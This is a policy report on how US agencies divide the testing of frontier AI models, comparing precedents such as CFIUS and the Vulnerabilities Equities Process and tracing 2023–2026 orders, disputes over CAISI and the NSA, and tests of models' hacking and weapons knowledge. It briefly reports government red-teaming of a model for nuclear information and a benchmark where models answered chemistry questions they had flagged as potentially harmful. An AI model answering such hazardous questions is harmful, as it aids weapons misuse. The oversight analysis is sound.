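The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. The Treasury chairs it and receives every filing. Eight other departments and White House offices can vote, including Defense, Justice and Commerce. For each case, the Treasury chooses at least one of them with relevant expertise to co-lead the review. For example, Defense might co-lead the review of a company that makes radar parts, and Energy might co-lead the review of a uranium supplier.

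After the Treasury accepts a full notice of a deal, CFIUS has 45 days to review it. If concerns remain, it has another 45 days to investigate. In extraordinary circumstances, the Treasury can extend the investigation by 15 days, but only if the head or deputy head of a lead agency asks in writing. The president then has 15 days to decide any case the committee sends him.

During the first 30 days, the Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat from the buyer, such as its ties to a foreign military. The co-leads combine this with their own analysis of the American business's weaknesses and the harm the buyer could do by exploiting them. By law, the Director has no vote on the committee and no policy role beyond supplying analysis. Having the Director assess the threat makes it harder for a department that favors a deal to play the threat down. The Director also has less reason to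 exaggerate it, having no say in the outcome.

When the committee clears a deal, senior officials from the Treasury and the co-lead agency certify to Congress that no national security concerns remain unresolved. Legislators therefore know which two departments to question if the deal later goes wrong.

The committee tries to reach consensus, and when it fails the president decides. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. The companies withdrew their first filing and submitted another in September 2024, which restarted the review period. When that period ended in December, the committee told President Biden that its members could not agree, and he blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the deal in June, after the companies signed an agreement that gave the government a special share with veto rights.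 Referring the case to the president settled the dispute among the departments, but it also meant that the decision could change after an election.

Companies often withdraw and refile when a case runs out of time, so the legal deadlines are less strict than they look. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) reported that 114 of the 207 full notices in 2025 went on to an investigation. The committee still cleared 67% of all covered deals in the first review period, according to MLex's *CFIUS annual report says it cleared two-thirds of covered transactions* (2026). That figure includes simpler deals filed on a short form and leaves out days lost to the government shutdown, which disrupted the committee's work for about a month and a half, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026).

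Most filings are voluntary. Companies make them anyway because the government generally cannot undo a deal the committee has cleared, but can break up one the committee has never seen.

### Whether to disclose a software flaw

When a government agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can report the flaw so the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign networks. The US government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, named for the interests ("equities") that different agencies have at stake. The White House published the current rules in November 2017.

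Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a widely used email server. If the flaw is new and not publicly known, the NSA should submit it as soon as practicable, with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with an interest then has five business days to agree or object. The Treasury might object to withholding this flaw because banks use the server. The agencies would then have seven business days to discuss the disagreement.

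If they still disagree, the case goes to a review board with members from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council and, in the end, to the president. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the agencies should tell the manufacturer within seven business days where possible. The board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year.

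The NSA runs the secretariat, although it uses such flaws itself and probably finds many of them. The secretariat has no extra vote, but it keeps the records and circulates the cases. In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cyber policy in the Obama White House, proposed moving this role to the Department of Homeland Security. But the NSA has the technical staff and secure systems for the work, so moving it would probably have slowed the process somewhat.

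The best-known example of the harm that withholding flaws can do is EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many users had not installed it when hackers published the tool in April. In May, attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, which forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The agencies had some form of review at the time, but the public doesn't know whether this flaw went through it.

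The secrecy also makes the process hard to judge. In 2015 the NSA claimed to have disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say how serious the other 9% were. An official report released in 2025 showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not include the number withheld, so nobody outside government can work out the proportion disclosed.

The process also exempts some flaws, such as those an agency has promised a contractor or an allied government not to share. The board will see fewer flaws as agencies sign more of these agreements.

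This matters for AI evaluation because a cyber test can reveal unknown flaws in real software. The agency that runs the test will then have information that others in government may want to use and that software makers need.

### A different lead for each job in a cyberattack

Reporting flaws can take weeks, but a cyberattack needs a faster response because the intruder may already be copying files. In July 2016 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41, which divides the federal response to a cyberattack by type of work. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads on finding and pursuing the attackers. Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads on helping victims repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence support. For a significant incident, the three form a coordination group, which cannot change any agency's legal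 powers. The directive has no timetable like the one for export licences.

The SolarWinds attack strained the arrangement. In December 2020 a security company found that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers had received the update, including several federal departments. On 13 December CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products. Within days the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group, with support from the NSA. In January 2021 the group said the hackers were probably Russian, and it wound down its work in April.

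In 2022 GAO reported that the group had given agencies and companies a useful central forum, but that sharing information among agencies was often slow and difficult. Naming a lead for each job settled who should contact the victim and who should pursue the hacker, but it did not give the leads access to each other's information.

The directive also left open who should set priorities before an attack. In 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator. GAO reviewed the national cyber strategy in September 2020 and found it unclear which official was ultimately responsible for carrying it out. National Security Council staff were coordinating the work, but GAO urged Congress to consider designating a leader by law.

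Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021, and the Senate confirmed Chris Inglis as its first head that June. The director advises the president and can review agencies' cyber budgets, but cannot command their operations. At first the White House also had a deputy national security adviser for cyber, so two officials could reasonably claim to lead. The office published a new strategy in 2023, but GAO noted the following year that the strategy lacked measures of whether it was working. Congress could question the director, but without those measures it had no good way to tell whether the office's leadership had improved security.

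### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging and regulating the industry. At first, the commission had a strong case for keeping both jobs, because it employed most of the people who understood reactors.

The conflict appeared early, in 1956, when a group of companies asked to build the Fermi reactor near Detroit. The commission's safety advisory committee reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could operate without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit that August and tried to keep the report private. The next year Congress established the committee in law and required it to publish its reports on reactor applications. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was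 hurt.

Congress had chosen a mild remedy that let outsiders see the advice but left the decision with the same people. Criticism grew as companies ordered many larger reactors. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the commission and its laboratories questioned its standards for emergency cooling systems, and critics accused the commission of playing down safety concerns to protect the industry.

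The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. In January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspecting civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, nuclear weapons and most of the laboratories. The Energy Department absorbed the second agency in 1977.

The split removed the duty to promote nuclear power, but many of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry under John Kemeny concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. The inquiry also found that the five commissioners managed the regulator poorly, and it proposed replacing them with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five-member commission but strengthened the chairman's powers.

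In later decades the industry complained that the regulator was too cautious, which is the error we would expect from a body with no duty to promote reactors. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work into a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its offensive and defensive staff in 2016. It created a separate Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, but under the same director. The NSA's defenders argue that people who break into networks learn how to protect them. The Commerce Department also still promotes American exports while deciding which ones to stop.

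For both agencies, the government manages the conflict by letting other departments object. This keeps the expertise together and costs less than a reorganisation. It works only if the other departments have the information and technical skill to object usefully, and GAO found export licensing weak in this respect.

### What voluntary AI testing could borrow

An exporter sends one application to BIS, and a foreign buyer sends one notice to the Treasury. Agencies could give AI developers a single point of contact too, without a new law, by agreeing that one office will request models and pass results to the others. But while an exporter can't choose where to apply, a developer that dislikes the office's questions can refuse to answer them, or can take its model to another agency unless the agencies have agreed to turn it away.

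Delay in export licensing hurts the company, which cannot ship without a licence, whereas delay in a voluntary AI programme would hurt the government, because the developer can release its model when the agreed period ends. The full export process takes three times as long as the 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 envisages. AI evaluators would therefore need a much shorter process for disputes, perhaps with one appeal, and would have to start building their tests before the model arrived.

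Of these arrangements, only export licensing clearly depends on counting an agency's silence as consent, and doing the same for AI would be riskier. An Energy official who doesn't respond to the fermenter application has at least had a chance to read it. An agency that says nothing about an AI model may have run out of time to test it. If the lead agency recorded that as "no objection", officials would mistake an unfinished test for a clean result. It would be safer to let the process continue but record that the agency had not finished testing the model.

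The president could create a process for escalating AI disputes between agencies by executive order, as Clinton did for export licences. This would be useful if, for instance, CAISI and the NSA disagreed about whether a model had passed a threshold. But the final decision would bind only the agencies. To make a developer delay a release or add safeguards, the government needs legal power over the developer, which it has only in particular cases, such as under the export controls it placed on Anthropic's models in 2026.

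A government can keep threat analysis separate from decisions without any power over companies, but American AI policy has moved towards combining the two. The Director of National Intelligence, whose role on CFIUS is limited to analysis, leads the Super Intelligence Force. The Director of the NSA helps to set the classified cyber test and also judges models against it. One person can do both jobs honestly, but other departments then find it harder to tell whether a warning reflects the evidence or a policy that person already favours.

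BIS and CFIUS also have more power to get information than AI testers, who depend on what a developer has agreed to provide. A false statement in an application voids an export licence, and CFIUS can demand documents and fine companies that break their agreements with it. AI testers could negotiate better terms with developers, but if a developer withheld something, their main remedy would be to say so or stop testing.

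CFIUS is the closest precedent for a programme that companies mostly join by choice, because it protects the deals it clears from later action. CAISI cannot offer developers a similar clearance. Congress would have to create one, along with a power to act against AI models that developers never submitted.

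## How has the United States divided the testing of AI models since 2023?

From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government could require AI developers to report on their most powerful models. Since then it has relied mainly on voluntary testing, and officials have argued over which agency should do it. President Biden's administration divided testing by type of danger and gave developers one office to deal with. President Trump's administration kept most of that division for 16 months, then in June 2026 set out a separate arrangement for cyber that gives the NSA the deciding role.

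### A duty to report

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a dual-use foundation model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model against theft, and the results of its own safety tests. The requirement provisionally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

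The order assigned other work to several agencies. NIST was to write guidelines for testing, the Energy Department was to build tools for assessing nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, and Homeland Security was to study how AI might help someone make such weapons. None of them had to test each new model. Developers ran the tests and sent the results to Commerce. The cut-off determined only who had to report, and no official was responsible for deciding whether a reported model was too dangerous.

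The Commerce Department set up CAISI in November 2023 to do much of the technical work. In August 2024, CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Congressional Research Service notes that these first agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers.

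Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finished a rule that would have required regular reports. The agreements continued because they were voluntary and did not depend on the order.

### One contact for developers and several leads

The Biden administration had by then issued a second directive, National Security Memorandum 25, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policy, dates to 24 October 2024. It divided the testing much more clearly than the 2023 order had:

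- CAISI became the main government contact for developers willing to have their models tested. It led unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models' ability to act on their own.
- The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had to become able to run fast classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks.
- The NNSA had to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers, in close coordination with CAISI and the NSA.
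- The Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI had to plan classified tests for chemical and biological weapons together.

The memorandum therefore named a domain lead for nuclear risk and for classified cyber work. For classified work on biology and chemistry, it asked three bodies for a plan, which left that domain furthest from having a working test. CAISI would also pass serious findings from any agency to the developer with advice on reducing the risk, but the developer did not have to follow it. No one had to combine the results from different domains into one judgement about a model.

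CAISI formed the TRAINS Taskforce four weeks later. According to NIST, the first members, including ten Energy Department laboratories, agreed to lend experts and equipment, develop new tests and jointly assess risks, including those involving conventional military capabilities. CAISI chaired the group, but the memorandum gave it no power to make another agency finish a test.

### CAISI keeps its role under Trump

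Trump did not rescind the memorandum along with the 2023 order, so the division by domain stayed in force. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI on 3 June 2025, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. But he kept it as industry's main government contact and as the lead for unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. He did not list nuclear risk, which the 2024 division had also left out of the institute's work.

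Lutnick also directed CAISI to assess foreign AI systems, follow international competition and oppose burdensome regulation abroad. These duties had little to do with testing American models for dangerous capabilities. They are more visible than that testing and compete with it for staff.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 strengthened CAISI's claim to lead. It recommended that CAISI evaluate advanced models for national security risks, with help from agencies that had expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. Read literally, this would make CAISI the lead even on nuclear risk, which the 2024 memorandum had assigned to the Energy Department. The plan's recommendations did not amend the memorandum, so the government could follow both as long as CAISI and the Energy Department cooperated.

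On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and evaluators from across government could take part in its tests. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI thus had agreements with five leading American developers. The count of 40 is hard to interpret because the announcement did not give the number of tests for each danger or the number that led a developer to change a model.

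For a few weeks that spring, one office handled access for all five companies, ran the unclassified tests and shared the findings with developers. It relied on the taskforce for much of its knowledge of threats. It could not act on a bad result or order anyone else to act.

### The dispute of spring 2026

CAISI's position was already less secure than the agreements made it appear. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. Earlier in the year the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

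That same month, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Information published the account in October, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays it. If the account is right, Commerce had agreed to share control of CAISI before the public heard of any dispute.

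The immediate cause of the dispute was Mythos, an Anthropic model that can carry out cyberattacks. It had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The article describes a contest between three groups:

- Commerce officials wanted to keep testing in a civilian body. They argued that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies took over, and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon.
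- National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to examine such models before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence.
- A pro-industry group feared that any formal process would slow American companies down.

Commerce took the 5 May announcement off the NIST website days later. The department gave no public explanation, and The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff did not get one either. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to remove the page while the White House worked out its executive order (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026)).

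The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May, but Trump cancelled it at the last minute, saying he worried that the order "could dull America's edge". The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web. Trump signed a different text 12 days later that does not mention CAISI.

The final order is public, as are the page's disappearance and Trump's cancellation of the ceremony and his reason for it. But the accounts of the motives and the line-up of the three groups come from unnamed people, some of whom probably belonged to one of the groups. The final order fits the claim that Commerce lost influence. It also fits a less dramatic explanation, that officials alarmed by a model that was good at hacking turned to the agencies that deal with hacking.

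### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 2 of the order of 2 June 2026, one of its two main parts, covers defence. It instructs CISA to issue directives for civilian federal networks and to help hospitals, local banks and utilities get better security tools, including access to covered frontier models where appropriate. It also requires the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA when forming its clearinghouse.

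The opening sentence of Section 3, which covers testing, puts the agencies in three ranks, according to the Federal Register text. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) must do the work. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). They coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". CAISI could contribute as part of NIST, but only as much as the first three agencies wanted.

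Clause 3(a) requires them to build the classified cyber benchmark and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. In the next sentence, the Director of the NSA makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both. Mingyan Liu objects that one official both sets and applies the standard, which assumes that the phrase covers both.

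The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The list leaves out NIST and the Treasury. NIST can comment on how the agencies build the test, but nobody has to consult it about a result. The Treasury helps build the test but has no stated role in applying it. The order does not require the Director to explain a decision that goes against the advice.

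Clause 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of early access, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days of early access. Choosing partners is the closest the section comes to the sixth task, acting on a result, because it gives officials some influence over who receives a powerful model first.

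Clause 3(c), which rules out mandatory licensing, limits only what agencies may do under this section, not their powers under other laws.

The table compares the order with the two Biden directives. "No one" means that the document gave nobody the task.

| Task | 2023 order | 2024 memorandum | June 2026 order (cyber only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Developers had to send reports to Commerce | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | Treasury, NSA and CISA design a voluntary scheme |
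| Describing the threat | Homeland Security and Energy, for weapons | No separate assignment | No separate assignment |
| Building tests | NIST wrote guidelines, Energy built tools | CAISI for unclassified tests, NSA for classified cyber, NNSA for nuclear | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Running tests | Developers | The same three bodies | Not stated |
| Judging the result | No one | CAISI or any agency that found a serious danger | Director of the NSA |
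| Acting on it | No one | CAISI could advise the developer | Government and developer choose early users together |
| Publishing or sharing | Results went to Commerce | CAISI informed the developer | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

The June order is the only one of the three to name a single official who judges a result, which improves accountability. But it does this for only one danger, and gives no one the equivalent job for biological, chemical or nuclear capabilities. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work and with what resources, because the order relies on money that agencies already have.

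### A second directive ends the 2024 memorandum

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The administration's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the 2024 memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

NSPM-11 mostly covers AI that military and intelligence agencies will use. It gives the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating such systems. These tests assess whether a system is reliable and stays under its operators' control, not whether a public model could help a criminal. The memorandum also directs the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to offer developers partnerships, which may include joint exercises that attack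 AI systems to find their weaknesses.

The memorandum's 15 addressees do not include the Commerce Secretary. A developer could now hear from CAISI about its agreement, from the Treasury and the NSA about the cyber framework, and from the four NSPM-11 bodies about a partnership. The memorandum asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", whereas the 2024 memorandum named one contact.

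Several parts of the 2024 arrangement continue under other authority. CAISI keeps the jobs that Lutnick gave it separately, and NIST's page on CAISI still listed them in late November 2026. The NSA's AI Security Center also continues, and NSPM-11 assigns it work. NIST reported in May that the TRAINS Taskforce had grown, but the taskforce has since lost the presidential directive it was carrying out.

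Testing AI models for nuclear risks has the weakest official basis. The NNSA still has the experts and the secure laboratories, and under the Action Plan, agencies with nuclear knowledge are still supposed to help CAISI. But neither June document repeats the instruction that made the NNSA responsible for testing models. The classified annex that NSPM-11 calls for may do so. If it does not, this testing depends on the NNSA choosing to continue it.

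### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported the halt to CAISI's public reports, describing it as a pause while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's account of the article names Cairncross as one of the officials behind the halt and describes the order as a win for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The sources were anonymous. Some officials reportedly thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

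The White House did not address the halt directly. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. The Journal connected the halt to fears that people could misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a public report that ranks models by their skill at hacking would also help criminals choose one, and a list of safeguards that failed would help them even more.

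Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the secrecy, but not to the NSA's role, in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI, through its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had warned American businesses away from unsafe products. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the two bodies work together and to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

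Senator Budd read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. That is a third possible meaning of "such a determination", since the sentence containing it directly follows a phrase about sharing. The words more naturally refer to the threshold, but Budd and his staff read the clause closely and reached a different view, which suggests that the agencies will need to clarify it.

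The halt was partial. On 8 July, CAISI finished *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its evaluation of a Chinese model, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July. CAISI estimated that the model's cyber skills matched those of an American model released in February. By mid-November, the NIST news page also listed joint work with UK AISI and a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing.

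In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially useful for causing harm.

Officials may have meant the halt to cover only American developers' models, or they may have relaxed it. Either way, CAISI now tells the public more about a Chinese model's hacking abilities than about those of the American models CAISI has privileged access to. Secrecy about an unreleased model protects both the public and the developer's confidential information, but this justification is weaker for a model that millions of people already use.

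### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

In mid-June, the government limited use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable. The DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes these as separate steps, while the Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. The Commerce Department made the formal decision, using export controls. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, and the order that called for it ruled out only licensing under the order itself.

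This account of the decision comes from Transformer, which relied partly on reporting by Politico. The officials who first discussed the response were Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler and three members of the White House staff. None came from the NSA or CISA, though either agency may have advised them. David Sacks, the former AI czar, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders also had influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access, while another White House official pushed for terms closer to what Sacks wanted.

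Transformer thought CAISI's apparent last-minute test mattered little. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and members of the administration on the Monday after the first discussions. Transformer also thought CAISI played only a minor role in the administration's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Much of this rests on unnamed sources, and a technical briefing can influence a decision even if no one present credits it. Evaluators also should not expect to make such a choice, which normally falls to political leaders because it affects trade, relations with allies and a large company's business. The more serious problem is that no one published a judgement connecting the test results to the restrictions. Because the administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models,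 even a short published finding would have helped outsiders tell whether officials were responding to the model or to the company.

The episode may also affect the voluntary framework. A developer that voluntarily submits a model for testing now knows that another part of the government can restrict it within days. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance.

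### The August framework

The June order set a deadline of 1 August for the benchmark and the voluntary framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that a White House official said the framework was ready on time and talks on the next steps had begun.

CAISI has a place in this framework, although the order only required the three agencies to consult its parent body. Transformer was told in the summer that CAISI would play a "crucial" role, and the Reuters report carried by CNA in October described it as having one, but neither explains what the role is. CAISI already had agreements and working relationships with developers, which gave the three agencies good practical reasons to use it, but the order does not require them to keep doing so.

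According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, and OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that called for internal controls and outside audits. The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter advised in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. CAISI's latest name comes from this change and does not signal new duties.

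Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He named four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

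The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what part the government should play in overseeing it (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). The deadline is about 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The Force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards among the Force's subjects, and reports that the administration could extend the work or transfer it elsewhere.

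Explaining the administration's reasoning to the Wall Street Journal, Clayton argued that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, also pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Unlike financial regulators, who can demand a bank's records, the Force has no such power over a developer. El Cronista also found that nothing released so far gave the Force a role in enforcing the September accord.

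On paper, the Force is a coordinator. It might settle disputes between agencies if its leaders have the president's backing, which CAISI never had. Biosecurity is on the agenda but may get less attention than other questions, because none of the people named comes from the health department, the Energy Department or Commerce.

### CAISI's position in November

On 12 October, The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to move CAISI's leadership closer to the people making AI policy.

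The Associated Press based its account of CAISI reporting informally to a White House office on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a separate report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science and technology advisers.

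Critics told the Associated Press that the closer relationship could let political staff soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought it might bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen. Officials largely passed over CAISI's tests in June, and evaluators who work close to officials are harder to ignore but also easier to pressure, particularly when they do not publish their results and no law protects them.

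The September accord also raises the question, asked by Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn, of what role government tests play if the largest companies are setting up internal evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that government testers have access to classified knowledge of threats. That answer applies best to the NSA and the weapons laboratories, and to CAISI only when they share that knowledge with it.

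The officials in charge kept changing. On 19 November, officials announced that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross. A person familiar with the change said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. He had helped lead the response to Mythos and carried out the June order. By then, Stephen Miller had succeeded Wiles as chief of staff, and the Senate had not yet confirmed a director for CISA, one of the three agencies that must maintain the cyber benchmark.

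## What can technical agencies do, and what can they not do?

The leaders of American AI policy changed repeatedly in 2026, but the specialists who can test a model still work in a few technical agencies. None of these agencies has everything it needs to do the testing, and most have another duty that could distort their results.

### Comparing the possible testers

An ideal tester would understand the weapon or attack in question, have access to secret information about who might use it, and employ engineers who can get a model to perform at its best. It would also have enough computing power, the trust of developers and no goal that conflicts with honest testing. The ratings below are rough judgements based on each body's public role.

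| Body | Subject knowledge | Secret threat information | AI engineering | Computing power | Developers' trust | Conflicting goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | Measurement; borrows weapons expertise | Mostly through partners | Strong but small | Mostly rented | High | Sits in a department that promotes American industry |
| NNSA and the national laboratories | Unmatched on nuclear weapons | Complete for nuclear design | Good | Among the largest in the world | Good where they have worked together | The laboratories also use the companies' AI |
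| NSA's AI Security Center | Excellent on intrusions | Extensive | Probably strong, but hard to judge from outside | Large and secret | Mixed | The NSA exploits software flaws itself |
| Homeland Security's science and weapons offices | Good on chemical and biological attacks | Good | Limited | Modest | Little tested | Department has a law enforcement role |
| Health agencies | Excellent on disease | Uneven | Aimed mainly at medical research | Good for research | Little tested | They fund and own laboratories |
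| Federally funded research centres | Varies by centre | Good, through sponsors | Strong at some | Varies | Fairly good | They depend on sponsors for work |

Universities, non-profits and companies run federally funded research centres under long-term government contracts. Examples include the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and several centres run by RAND and MITRE. Most Energy Department laboratories, including the three that work on nuclear weapons, are legally such centres too. Federal rules require the centres to protect companies' confidential data and bar them from using their special access to compete with private firms. That makes them useful to a lead agency that needs experts quickly, although a centre may hesitate to criticise the department that pays it.

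Expertise in biology is more scattered than expertise in nuclear weapons. The health agencies know how pathogens behave in patients, while Homeland Security's science directorate has a laboratory at Fort Detrick that studies how attackers might use them. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the department's weapons-of-mass-destruction office in 2024, told FedScoop in *DHS official* that her office concentrated on chemical and biological threats because so much of the relevant information was on the open internet, where AI models could learn it. She left nuclear threats to the Energy Department, which was writing a classified report. Callahan also thought AI companies wanted to test for these dangers but were "not quite sure exactly how".

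Deep subject knowledge does not guarantee a good test, as the CDC's faulty COVID-19 kits and Homeland Security's flawed Bioterrorism Risk Assessment showed. An AI evaluation also needs people who know how models behave, and CAISI probably has the best claim to that skill among the civilian bodies. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff some of the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow their developers' intentions. In testimony to the House science committee, Tim Fist suggested NIST as a home for a technical team on AI because of its credibility, flexible hiring and relatively high pay, though he acknowledged that national security was not its main mission.

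The Energy Department's enormous supercomputers give it only a limited advantage over other agencies in evaluating AI models. CAISI could test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through ordinary cloud services, and it rented chips to run Chinese models whose developers had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A large computer helps more when evaluators want to retrain a model or run thousands of long hacking attempts.

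### How the NNSA helped Anthropic recognise weapons questions

The NNSA began testing an Anthropic model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its specialists "red teamed" the model by trying to get it to reveal dangerous nuclear information. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed no one had done before with a model of this kind.

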